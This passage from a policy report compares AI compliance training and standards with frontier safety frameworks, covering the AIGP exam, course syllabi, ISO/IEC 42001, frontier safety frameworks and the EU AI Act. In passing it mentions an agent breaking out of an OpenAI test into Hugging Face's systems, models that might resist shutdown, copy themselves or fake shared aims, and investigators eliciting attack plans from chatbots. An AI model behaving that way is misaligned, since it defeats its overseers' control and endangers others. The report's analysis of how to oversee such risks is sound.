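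The best-known teams that OpenAI has closed worked on frontier safety. In May 2024, it dissolved its Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it. The team had worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left, and other research teams took over its work. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products, then joined Anthropic to do similar research. In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI at or above human level. It disbanded its small mission alignment team in February 2026.

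People have also left without their teams closing. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026), a Scripps News report from the same month, describes researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigning publicly within about a week and warning about the risks. In October 2026, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI developers should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

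There is no sign that Microsoft or Meta gave the money or posts from the teams they closed to frontier safety, and Meta moved most of its team's staff to product development. The closures therefore do little to support the claim that fear of catastrophe displaces work on present harms, even though they came in the year when warnings about extinction reached governments. Compliance did not visibly gain when OpenAI closed its teams, either. Leike moved from one frontier safety group to another, and his complaint was about products. In these cases, both kinds of work seem to have lost out to the race to build and sell AI, much as advocates of both lost influence in the US government's AI policy.

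When a company closes a team, the work may continue elsewhere. OpenAI was expanding its Preparedness team in 2026, after all three closures, and the largest estimate of its safety staff dates from the same year. Members of a dissolved central team can become more useful if they join product groups and influence a design from the start. But they may then report to managers who have a launch date to meet, and no longer have a separate leader who can object on their behalf.

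People who leave frontier labs can also take their expertise into work that both fields need. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until he left the company, and later became the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes independent checks on frontier developers. He moved from frontier safety into assurance, the opposite of the direction emphasised in the institution-building view.

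## What each group is taught

Compliance certificate courses cover very little about dangerous capabilities or loss of control, and frontier safety courses cover very little about privacy, discrimination law or auditing. Someone moving between the fields would have to learn much of the new job. Both groups do learn about testing systems, and a few university courses teach both fields seriously.

### The main compliance exam

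The IAPP's certificate for AI governance professionals, the AIGP, is a useful guide to compliance training because the association publishes a detailed outline of its exam. IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) lists compliance, risk and legal staff among the certificate's intended candidates, along with data scientists and AI project managers. According to IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026), the three-hour exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, some based on case studies. The guide recommends at least 30 hours of study.

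Version 2.1 of the outline, in force since February 2026, has four domains, each with a minimum and maximum number of questions.

| Domain | Questions | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations of AI governance | 16–20 | What AI is, why it needs governance, company policies and expectations |
| Laws, standards and frameworks | 19–23 | Privacy law, other existing laws, AI-specific laws, industry standards |
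| Governing AI development | 21–25 | Design, training and test data, release, monitoring |
| Governing AI deployment and use | 21–25 | Whether to deploy a system, how to assess it, how to manage its use |

These ranges total 77 to 93 questions, with a midpoint of 85. The remaining items are probably unscored trial questions, which are common in professional exams.

Each domain consists of several competencies, each with a list of indicators describing what a candidate should know or be able to do. Frontier safety could come up in five places, though an examiner could also write an ordinary compliance question for each.

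The outline gives "misalignment with objectives" as an example of a risk. In frontier safety, misalignment usually means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, possibly while hiding them. In a compliance class, it could mean that a customer service chatbot keeps its calls short by getting rid of people with difficult problems. Both systems fail to do what their designers wanted, but a candidate could understand the chatbot example without having heard of deceptive models.

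One indicator covers general-purpose models. A question on it might be about systemic risk or about the documents a developer has to give its customers.

The outline also mentions agentic architectures, the designs behind AI agents. A company needs to know which accounts its agent can use and who approves its payments. The company may never consider that an agent could escape a test and break into another company's systems, as happened to Hugging Face.

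The last two places are red teaming and controls to deactivate a system. Red teaming includes both attacking a chatbot to make it reveal customer data and trying to get a model to help with a biological weapon. A bank can deactivate its loan tool by disconnecting it, but a frontier developer also has to consider that a model might resist being switched off.

### How many questions concern frontier risk

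Questions about frontier risk are most likely to come from two indicators, the one on AI risks in general and the one on general-purpose models. The outline gives a number of questions for each competency but not for each indicator, so an estimate has to assume that each competency's questions are spread evenly across its indicators. If so, the two indicators together account for about two or three of the 77 to 93 questions, or 2% to 4%. A candidate who divided 30 hours of study in the same proportion would spend roughly 40 to 70 minutes on them.

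The estimate of two or three questions could be too high or too low. A question about AI risks in general may well be about bias, while a question about red teaming, which the estimate leaves out, could involve a dangerous capability. The number also varies between candidates, because the exam has several versions (called "forms" in IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*) and some questions appear on only one. The study guide's three sample questions cover what makes a system explainable, what an impact assessment is for and what to monitor after release. They fit the general picture, but three questions are a tiny sample.

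An exam outline also doesn't list everything a course might teach or a professional might know. The IAPP sells separate training, and an instructor could spend an hour on loss of control even if the exam doesn't test it. Other candidates may learn only what they need to pass. IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025), the previous version of the outline, describes its purpose as documenting the knowledge and skills the exam assesses.

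The exam's content could change fairly quickly. The IAPP typically updates 10% to 15% of each version of the exam every year, enough to add several questions on frontier risk in one revision. Certificate holders do not retake the exam, but they have to earn continuing education credits. The profession grew out of privacy work, and the study guide still calls this "continuing privacy education".

### Certificates for auditors and risk managers

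ISACA has three AI certificates, each with a 90-question exam. One is for auditors (*What is covered on the AAIA exam?*), one for risk managers (*What is covered on the AAIR exam?*), and one for security managers (*What is covered on the AAISM exam?*).

| Certificate | Domains and their share of the exam |
|---|---|
| AI audit (AAIA) | Governance and risk 33%, AI operations 46%, auditing tools and techniques 21% |
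| AI risk (AAIR) | Risk governance 37%, life cycle risk 21%, running a risk programme 42% |
| AI security management (AAISM) | Governance 31%, risk management 31%, technologies and controls 38% |

None of the three exam outlines mentions loss of control over AI or AI help with making weapons. All three cover threats, suppliers and incident response, so a candidate will learn how to investigate an attack on a company's AI system and whom to notify. The risk exam also covers human oversight at critical decision points. Frontier developers need people with these skills too, although the exams apply them to ordinary companies.

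The word "aligned" also has a different meaning here. Auditors must make sure AI systems are "aligned to business objectives, policies, and procedures". A model that did exactly what a reckless company wanted would pass that test. Candidates for the risk exam must similarly judge uses of AI by the organisation's risk appetite, meaning how much risk it is willing to accept. This makes sense when the company would bear most of the loss, but it is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because most of the people harmed would have had no say in how much risk the company accepted.

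The audit exam tests whether candidates can plan an audit, choose a sample, collect evidence and report the results, which frontier courses mostly leave out. These topics make up only about a fifth of the exam, probably because candidates already know the basics. When the certificate launched, it was open to people who already held a recognised qualification in auditing or accountancy, though ISACA has since changed the entry requirements.

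### What frontier safety courses teach

BlueDot Impact, a London-based non-profit, runs free online courses that many people take as an introduction to frontier safety. The usual starting point is *AGI Strategy*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The course's unit on harm covers loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. The course already has a session on responding to the Hugging Face break-in of summer 2026.

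Students can then specialise. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours, the same as the minimum preparation time the IAPP recommends for the AIGP. It covers methods for training models to behave well, testing them for dangerous abilities, studying their internal workings and limiting the damage if they misbehave. In one exercise, students choose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and spend an hour on how that company tests for safety. The course is an introduction, and would not be enough to train a privacy lawyer as an evaluator.

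BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* has the name most similar to the compliance certificate's, but BlueDot describes it as "not a course on corporate compliance or internal AI-use policies". The 40-hour course covers the policies and institutions that influence the development of advanced AI. Its units include evaluations, competition between developers and whether to slow development, but none is on privacy or discrimination. An employer who sees "AI governance" on a CV could easily misunderstand what the applicant has studied.

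BlueDot Impact has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and the IAPP has sold a similar number of AI governance courses. BlueDot has raised $71 million and charges students nothing, while candidates for the IAPP's AIGP certification, or their employers, pay to take the exam and maintain the certification, so one kind of training is unlikely to take much funding from the other. BlueDot counts only "100s" of its former students as now working to make AI go well. Many of the rest may have taken what they learned into other jobs, though nobody has published how many work in compliance.

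MATS, a research fellowship, is much smaller and more intensive. Fellows spend ten weeks on a project with an experienced researcher, and MATS's *Summer 2026* announced a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS provides housing, a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing. It reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. MATS influences who enters frontier safety far more directly than a short online course does, but part of its success must come from choosing applicants who were already likely to enter the field.

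MATS's *Policy and Governance* track includes research on export controls, international agreements and dangerous capabilities. One of its groups works on AI auditing and evaluation standards, which is close to compliance work. The track has accepted people from law and public administration, among many other fields. But when MATS advertised its autumn 2026 programme, it particularly encouraged policy professionals with experience in national security, cybersecurity, US-China relations, biosecurity or nuclear policy to apply, and did not mention privacy or compliance.

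### How much compliance is in a frontier textbook

A widely used textbook gives a rough measure of how much people learning AI safety are taught about compliance. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), by Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, spends about 11 of its roughly 490 pages on fairness. Those pages explain where bias comes from, different ways to define fairness and how to reduce unfair results. Another seven pages cover law, but they belong to a chapter on what goals to give AI systems, and their headings concern the case for law and the need for ethics, so they are unlikely to prepare anyone to advise a bank on discrimination law. Assurance gets about one page, and privacy has no section of its own.

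The omission is intentional. Hendrycks explains in the introduction that other writers already cover many present harms well, including privacy breaches and misinformation, so the book concentrates on new and potentially irreversible dangers. This focus is reasonable, and becomes a problem only if students read nothing else and assume the book covers all of "AI safety, ethics, and society".

The book has more in common with compliance in its 60-page chapter on safety engineering. The chapter explains separation of duties, which prevents one person from controlling every step of a risky process, and least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access it needs. An auditor would recognise both. This supports the argument that the two fields overlap more in safety engineering than in privacy work.

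Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Canada for 2026–27, recommends the textbook alongside lecture notes from other frontier safety courses. The course covers power-seeking and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it). Courses that borrow from each other in this way probably also share the same gaps.

### University courses

University courses vary much more than the professional ones. *AI Safety* (Barak, 2025), a graduate course at Harvard, is at one extreme. Students need to be comfortable with proofs, probability and machine learning. They attend classes on attacks, interpretability and scheming, and run experiments such as giving a model impossible tasks to see whether it lies. Several guest lecturers come from frontier developers. Barak also works at OpenAI, and discloses this in the syllabus as a possible conflict of interest. "Standards-setting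 & audits" is a single line under a class on emotional reliance and persuasion, and the schedule lists no class on privacy or discrimination law.

Other courses are mainly about present harms. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026) examined six courses on subjects such as fairness, responsible AI and computational ethics. The more technical ones connected methods such as supervised learning to harms such as profiling and misinformation. The broader ones covered recommender systems, content moderation and managing AI throughout its life cycle. These courses would give students a good start in compliance, but the reported findings do not mention catastrophic risk.

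Some introductory courses spend a little time on both responsible AI and AI safety. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes an undergraduate course of the same name at the University of Texas at Austin, which has one week on bias and fairness and another on alignment and existential threats. Stanford's *Introduction to AI Safety* also covers fairness, but mainly as a technical problem, along with robustness and interpretability.

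A technical course can cover a compliance topic, such as privacy, without teaching the rules a company has to follow. *Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) compares AI safety and ethics courses in several countries. It reports that Carnegie Mellon's course on trustworthy AI teaches privacy through memorisation, which is when a model can reproduce personal details from its training data. A student may learn how to extract someone's address from a model without learning when a company is allowed to collect it.

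Phan and colleagues found that the Japanese courses mostly taught ethics and general knowledge of AI, with less technical practice than the other courses they reviewed. Their comparison is only a rough guide, because they chose the courses as illustrations and their table rates technical practice at Princeton as "limited" although the text describes coding projects there that repeat or extend published safety research.

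A seven-week course in Japan covered alignment, agents and governance without any programming. Each group of students chose a risk and planned how to test for it and reduce it. Of the 35 students, 19 answered a survey afterwards, and 16 of those felt they had at least somewhat achieved the goal of reasoning about ethics and safety. These were self-ratings, so they do not prove that the students could do this. Still, the course may be a practical way to introduce frontier topics to people who cannot code, including many compliance staff.

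### A course that teaches both

The best example of combined teaching is a Stanford course from autumn 2025, described in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025). Its teachers come from law, political science and computer science. One of them, Reich, had recently advised the US AI Safety Institute, and another, Anka Reuel, was a vice-chair for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI.

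The discrimination class covers mathematical definitions of fairness and how they relate to civil rights law. One definition, demographic parity, requires a system to approve each group at the same rate. The privacy class has readings on European data protection and an article from the IAPP. Later classes cover national security, evaluations and company governance. For the governance class, students read both NIST's risk management framework, which many compliance teams use, and Anthropic's frontier safety framework.

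One assignment uses the same method for both fields. Students pick a capability or property of a model, such as deception, persuasion or fairness, then criticise the existing tests and design a better one. They choose data and measurements and explain how a regulator could use the results. A student who chose fairness would practise much of what is needed to plan a test for deception, but would not gain the specialist knowledge to carry it out well.

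However, the assignment is only for students from outside the law school. Law students instead write a research paper and take part in a group policy memo. The usual division of skills partly persists even in this course, because future lawyers, who are the most likely to end up in compliance, can finish it without designing a test.

These syllabuses cannot show whether teaching in the two fields is moving apart, because they come from a few well-known universities and mostly from a single year. They do show that the separation is avoidable. A 2025 Oxford course, described in *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025), combined technical alignment with its social aspects, and its guest tutors included Marta Ziosi, lead author of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Most students cannot take courses like these, though, and someone already working in compliance is more likely to take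 a professional certificate.

### What professionals learn outside exams

Compliance professionals also learn from conferences and professional news, where frontier safety is becoming more visible. On 4 December 2026 the IAPP published *A view from DC*, an opinion column by Zweifel-Keegan on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build their own successors. Zweifel-Keegan explains that this worries policymakers because, if the process sped up enough, people might no longer be able to understand new systems or respond to their dangers in time.

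Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the IAPP's Washington office, gives readers a fairly detailed introduction. He explains that earlier laws treated a frontier model as a finished product that could be checked at certain points, while newer proposals try to control the speed of development itself. He reports that US government investigators got four widely used AI platforms, including ChatGPT and Claude, to produce feasible plans for attacks that would harm national security and the economy. Many of his readers work for companies whose employees use these platforms every day. He also mentions a California report that would give the state's AI auditors a role in overseeing automated AI research, which could become paid work for some IAPP members.

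Harvard's students had a class on recursive self-improvement in October 2025, almost 14 months earlier. The delay is understandable, since few compliance officers could use the subject in their work until legislators took it up. IAPP members may have read about it elsewhere in the meantime.

Readers of a column like this learn what a risk is but not how to test for it, and professionals don't have to read it to stay certified. Still, it is evidence against the idea that compliance professionals are learning less and less about frontier safety. The AIGP outline, which probably gives the topic two or three questions, may lag behind what the profession's association now considers worth knowing.

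## What the standards require

Compliance standards mostly set out how a company must organise its decisions about AI risk, but let it choose how much risk to accept. Frontier safety frameworks list specific dangers and the safeguards each requires, but developers write their own frameworks and can change them. A developer can have both, as Anthropic does. Some newer European rules combine features of the two.

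### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international management-system standard for AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces it without changes. The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products, from a sole trader to OpenAI. Its clauses follow the same order as those in ISO's standards on quality and information security, so a company that already meets either can extend its existing routines to AI.

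A company first identifies its role for each AI system, such as developer, supplier or user. It then writes down which of its activities the management system covers. This scope can be a single part of the company, and the requirements then apply only to that part. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore check its scope.

The company also sets its own risk criteria, the rules it uses to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Suppose two developers each estimate a 5% annual chance that criminals will use their new model in a billion-dollar cyberattack. If one accepts a chance of up to 1% and the other up to 10%, only the first has to reduce the risk. Both conform to the standard, as long as no law or contract sets a stricter limit.

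This freedom makes sense because the standard is meant for sectors as different as health, defence, finance and energy, and no single limit would suit them all.

Staff then assess each risk by considering the consequences for the company, individuals and society and, where applicable, how likely the harm is. A separate impact assessment covers the effects on people and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. The company repeats both assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes.

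The company chooses controls to reduce the risks and compares them with a reference list of 38. The list includes a way for staff to report concerns, records of where data came from, logs of events while a system is in use, and a process for checking suppliers. The company can leave out a control if it explains why in a document called a statement of applicability. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

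Internal auditors check at planned intervals whether the company follows the standard and its own rules, and whether the arrangements work in practice. They can be employees, but the company must choose them so that the audit is objective and impartial. If staff find a breach, the company must correct it, look for the cause and find out whether it could happen elsewhere.

Companies can choose to be certified by an outside body. iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, a catalogue entry for the standard, lists BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV among the certifiers. Their auditors normally read the company's documents, then interview staff and inspect records to see whether practice matches. They would object if a company had never considered misuse of its AI, but would have much less reason to object if it had considered misuse carefully and accepted a large risk.

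### NIST's voluntary guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the bank with the loan tool, governing means deciding who is responsible, and mapping means working out whom the tool affects and how. Measuring includes testing for errors and bias, and managing means deciding what to do about the results. Ziosi and colleagues note that mapping also covers effects on communities and society. NIST does not certify companies against the framework.

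In 2024 NIST added a profile that applies the framework to generative AI. It lists 12 risks, including privacy, harmful bias, false statements that a model presents confidently, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also identifies misuse and unsafe repurposing as sources of risk. A bank's compliance team working through the list would see the weapons risk but could reasonably leave most of it to the model's developer.

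The second draft of NIST's guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published in January 2025, is much closer to a frontier safety framework. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many uses, and "dual-use" ones could also cause serious harm. The guidance advises developers to work out who might misuse a planned model and how, and to estimate the model's abilities before building it. They should then protect the model from theft, test it, deal with the risk before release and watch for misuse afterwards.

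These documents are evidence that the two fields have not completely separated, since one agency produced guidance for both and put bias and weapons on the same list. But all of the guidance is voluntary, so a company can use the parts it finds relevant and ignore the rest.

### A European standard tied to the law

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes standards to support the EU AI Act. CEN-CENELEC announced the first, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. StandICT.eu's listing of the final version, *Artificial intelligence*, describes the standard as primarily for organisations that supply high-risk systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it has applied since 14 October 2026.

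CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, borrows heavily from ISO/IEC 42001 but defines some important terms differently. The draft defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm to people, their rights, property or the environment, while ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the effect of uncertainty, whether good or bad. "Quality" in the draft means compliance with the AI Act, whereas in ordinary quality management it includes what customers expect.

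The draft also gives a company less freedom than ISO/IEC 42001 does. The company has to turn each legal requirement into features that its staff can check. It must plan reproducible tests with numerical limits or other verifiable pass criteria, and cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. It still chooses many of the limits. The draft recommends consulting the people a system might harm, starting before design work begins. For a recruitment tool, that means talking to workers and their representatives.

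EN 18286 therefore comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to requiring evidence of safety, but mostly for systems with a stated purpose, such as sorting job applications. Its draft counts a death or the irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as a "serious incident", but gives developers no method for finding out whether a general-purpose model could help an attacker cause such an incident.

### What frontier frameworks contain

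A frontier safety framework starts with dangerous capabilities. METR compared the 12 frameworks that developers had published by December 2025 and found that they most often covered help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Some also covered models that copy themselves onto other computers, manipulate people on a large scale, or pretend to share their developers' aims.

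| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Oversight of how the company applies the framework | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security to prevent theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

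All 12 frameworks include oversight and updating, which any compliance officer would recognise. Only seven include efforts to bring out a model's full abilities. This skill is specific to frontier safety, and a reassuring test result can't be trusted without it. The table counts mentions, so a vague intention counts as much as a firm commitment.

Developers write their thresholds in words that take expert judgement to interpret. Microsoft, for example, rates the weapons risk as high if a model gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert working on a new threat, or to someone with a general science education working on a known one. Two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model's help was meaningful.

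### The EU code and the Frontier Model Forum

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has a Safety and Security chapter for models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it agrees to write a safety framework, identify and analyse risks, decide whether they are acceptable, put safeguards in place and report serious incidents. It always has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

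These steps closely resemble ordinary risk management, but the code also limits how a developer can set its criteria. METR quotes a rule that developers must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, with at least one tier beyond what the model has reached. A developer therefore has to decide how it would handle a more dangerous model before building one, when there is less commercial pressure to release it. The developer still chooses where to set the tiers.

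The Frontier Model Forum also tries to make developers' practices more consistent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023. It publishes technical guidance on testing and managing risks from frontier models. Ziosi and colleagues cite its work on making capability thresholds more robust and on the lack of a common baseline for comparing models. They regard such guidance as specific and easy to update, unlike many formal standards. The disadvantage is that the forum's members are the companies whose conduct its guidance describes.

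### Where established risk management and frontier practice disagree

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi and colleagues, sets out the main disagreements. The most basic is over frontier developers' use of capability thresholds instead of limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. The same capability can create very different risks, depending on who can use the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Capability thresholds also work badly for harms such as discrimination, which a model can cause without being especially capable.

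In the developers' defence, a company that had to state the probability of a catastrophe might give a precise number based on little evidence, whereas it can at least test whether a model can break into a hardened browser. The EU code requires tiers based on capabilities and lets developers add estimates of risk.

A second disagreement concerns what to compare a model with. The established practice is to check whether the risk that remains after safeguards is below a fixed limit. Many frontier developers instead assess marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to the risk that already exists. Some use human performance or an earlier state of the world as the baseline, while others use their own previous model or a competitor's.

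If the baseline moves with each release, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose developers accept any model that is no more than 10% riskier than the last one. After ten releases, the risk could be about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰). European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to introduce no more risk than the current state of the art.

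Fixed baselines avoid this problem. Under its framework, OpenAI decides whether a model gives a novice too much help with biological or chemical threats by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. That baseline will not rise as models improve, though it will become harder to reconstruct.

Risk managers also normally begin with a product's purpose, its users and the system's boundary. A frontier model has thousands of purposes, and a company that adapts the model becomes part user and part developer. There is no standard way to list who is responsible for each part of the supply chain. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to define its role, but one company may have several.

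Those who follow established practice are probably right that frontier frameworks don't adequately cover how people deploy a model. Ziosi and colleagues find that many frameworks focus on a model's abilities and tendencies and give less coverage to the tools and access it has. The Hugging Face break-in during an OpenAI test shows why access matters, because an agent with no route to outside systems could not have broken into them.

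Some of the difficulty would remain under any standard because the technology is new. Engineers know from long experience how often a valve fails, but many AI safeguards have little track record in real use. A developer can therefore list a safeguard in its documents without knowing how reliable it is.

### One model that may help with cyberattacks

Suppose a developer is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 and has a framework like OpenAI's. It has trained a model that, according to early tests, might substantially help with cyberattacks.

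Under the standard, staff first check whether the model is within the management system's scope. If the scope covers only commercial products, a model used only by employees may fall outside it, even though thieves could steal that model and use it for attacks.

If the model is in scope, the company has to assess foreseeable misuse, which clearly includes hacking. The standard's guidance gives staff little help with this. Its discussion of misuse mentions access to loans, election interference and deepfakes. Its examples of security threats specific to AI are attacks on the AI system itself, such as stealing the model or tampering with its training data.

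Staff then estimate the likelihood and consequences of an attack and compare the result with the company's criteria. They might limit who gets access, monitor accounts and train the model to refuse hacking requests. They also set conditions for release, test the model against them and write a deployment plan. If managers accept the remaining risk, the company can release the model.

The company decides how hard its testers try to make the model hack, how strongly to protect the model from theft, and whether to stop training. It could keep its certificate whether it did all of this well or did much less.

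According to METR, a model reaches the High threshold in OpenAI's framework if its abilities significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if they create a threat with no ready precedent. A High model needs suitable security during development and safeguards before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

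This is why OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra while it was still testing whether the model had reached the Critical level. A company that followed only ISO/IEC 42001 might have done the same, but the standard would not have required it to.

The standard covers some harms that a framework could miss. A model might help petty criminals defraud small businesses without coming near the High threshold. The developer would still have to consider the victims in its impact assessment, because the standard applies to effects on individuals as well as society.

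The developer could also combine the two by adopting the framework's thresholds as its risk criteria under ISO/IEC 42001. Releasing a High model without the required safeguards would then breach its own management system, and internal auditors would have to report the breach to managers. An auditor wouldn't need hacking skills to notice that a release came before the required test. This is a practical way for compliance to support frontier safety, but the developer could still choose weak thresholds or relax them later through its normal procedure for changes.

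### What Anthropic's two documents attest

Anthropic had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system by January 2025. In its announcement, Anthropic called this "accredited certification", which means that another body has checked the certifier's competence. Anthropic provides the certificate through its online Trust Center.

Anthropic lists the certificate in a support article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the service that lets other companies build on its models. The article refers readers elsewhere for questions about consumer products. It does not establish which activities the certificate covers, so a customer would need to check the scope on the certificate itself.

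The certificate is evidence that an outside body examined Anthropic's management system within that scope and found that it met the standard. The certificate does not establish that Claude is safe, that Anthropic's tests would detect a dangerous capability, or that Anthropic's risk criteria are strict.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with catastrophic risk. The company calls it a "voluntary framework" and a "living document". It is much better evidence of what Anthropic says it will do than of what it has done. Anthropic had published nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year, while ISO/IEC 42001 was still in its first edition.

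GovAI reports that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic moved away from such firm commitments in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky accepts that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding than it was.

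Frequent revision is partly a strength, because a threshold written for the models of 2023 may not suit those of 2026. Anthropic, for example, revised one of its thresholds in May 2026. An outsider has to read each new version to see whether a change reflects better knowledge or a weaker commitment. The ISO certificate helps little here, because a company can weaken its safety policy while following every procedure for changing it.

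ISO certification provides an outside check on process, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with catastrophic risk but remains under the company's control. External review could bring the two closer together. The policy's February edition has sections on how to select outside reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews should contain. A reviewer who can question the safety argument itself provides a check that ISO certification does not.

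### Who writes the standards

SC 42, a subcommittee on AI, prepared ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). According to the standard's foreword, national standards bodies take part through such committees, and other international organisations can contribute. The final draft lists ANSI, the American standards institute, as the subcommittee's secretariat. Voting on that draft opened on 6 October 2023, 17 days after Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, so the drafters had almost no chance to learn from frontier frameworks.

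Denmark's standards body runs the secretariat of the European committee, JTC 21. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC, a European consumer organisation, with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. StandICT.eu lists a German specialist, Christian Grafenauer, as a convenor.

Lists of countries and organisations give little information about committee members' expertise. A national delegation might include a bank's compliance officer, a university researcher or an engineer from a frontier developer. Counting committee members by employer and speciality would be a good way to test how separate the two fields are in standards work.

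Some people do work on both sides. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the EU code's rules on risk assessment, and her co-authors on *Open Problems* include people from the AI Standards Lab. The paper takes much of its structure from ISO's standards.

It is unclear whether any committee has begun a full standard for frontier models. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 lists the main European AI standards then in preparation, on subjects including risk management, data quality, bias, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. None is specifically about dangerous capabilities or loss of control, but the list was incomplete and the programme was still changing. EU lawmakers expected a standard for the most capable models, since they let developers rely on the code of practice only until one exists. In the US, NIST's draft guide to evaluating uplift covers one part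 of the subject.

Models change so quickly that capability thresholds fixed in a frontier standard could be out of date before the standard was approved. The standard could instead specify how developers should test a model, how hard they should try to bring out its abilities and what they must report, and leave the thresholds to a code that regulators can revise more easily. Developers could then no longer choose their own test methods, and outsiders could compare companies' results.

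## How laws divide the two kinds of risk

The EU deals with both kinds of risk in one law, while American states pass a separate law for each. In 2026 Colorado weakened its rules on uses of AI such as hiring and lending, and the EU postponed similar rules. In the same months Illinois joined California and New York in regulating frontier developers. The known reasons for the setbacks in Colorado and Europe have little to do with frontier safety, although the timing makes it look as if frontier rules are displacing the others.

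### The EU AI Act's two tracks

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply to AI used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. They also cover AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must manage its risks, document its design, make human oversight possible and run a quality management system. Deployers have fewer duties, such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring the system in use. National authorities do most of the enforcement.

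A general-purpose model carries systemic risk because of what it can do, but capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses computing power as a first test. A model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is just as capable. The developer must test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can use the EU code of practice to show that it complies. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers directly.

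In the loan example, the bank built its own tool on a developer's model, so it would probably be both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. The developer would have its own duties even if no bank used the model. The two tracks meet at one point, because the developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it technical information about the model's abilities and limits. This gives the bank a legal claim to some of the evidence, though much less than the safety case that the fictional RobotCorp needed.

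The timetables of the two tracks are now far apart. An amendment usually called the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The law firms White & Case (in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and VdA set out the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
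| Commission's power to fine the developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay gave the bank 16 extra months and the developer none. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, it was meant to ensure that technical standards, official guidelines and national authorities were in place before enforcement began. This is plausible, since the first of the European standards, EN 18286, only appeared that July. The frontier track needed less preparation because it has a single EU-wide supervisor and few developers, and its code of practice was ready in 2025.

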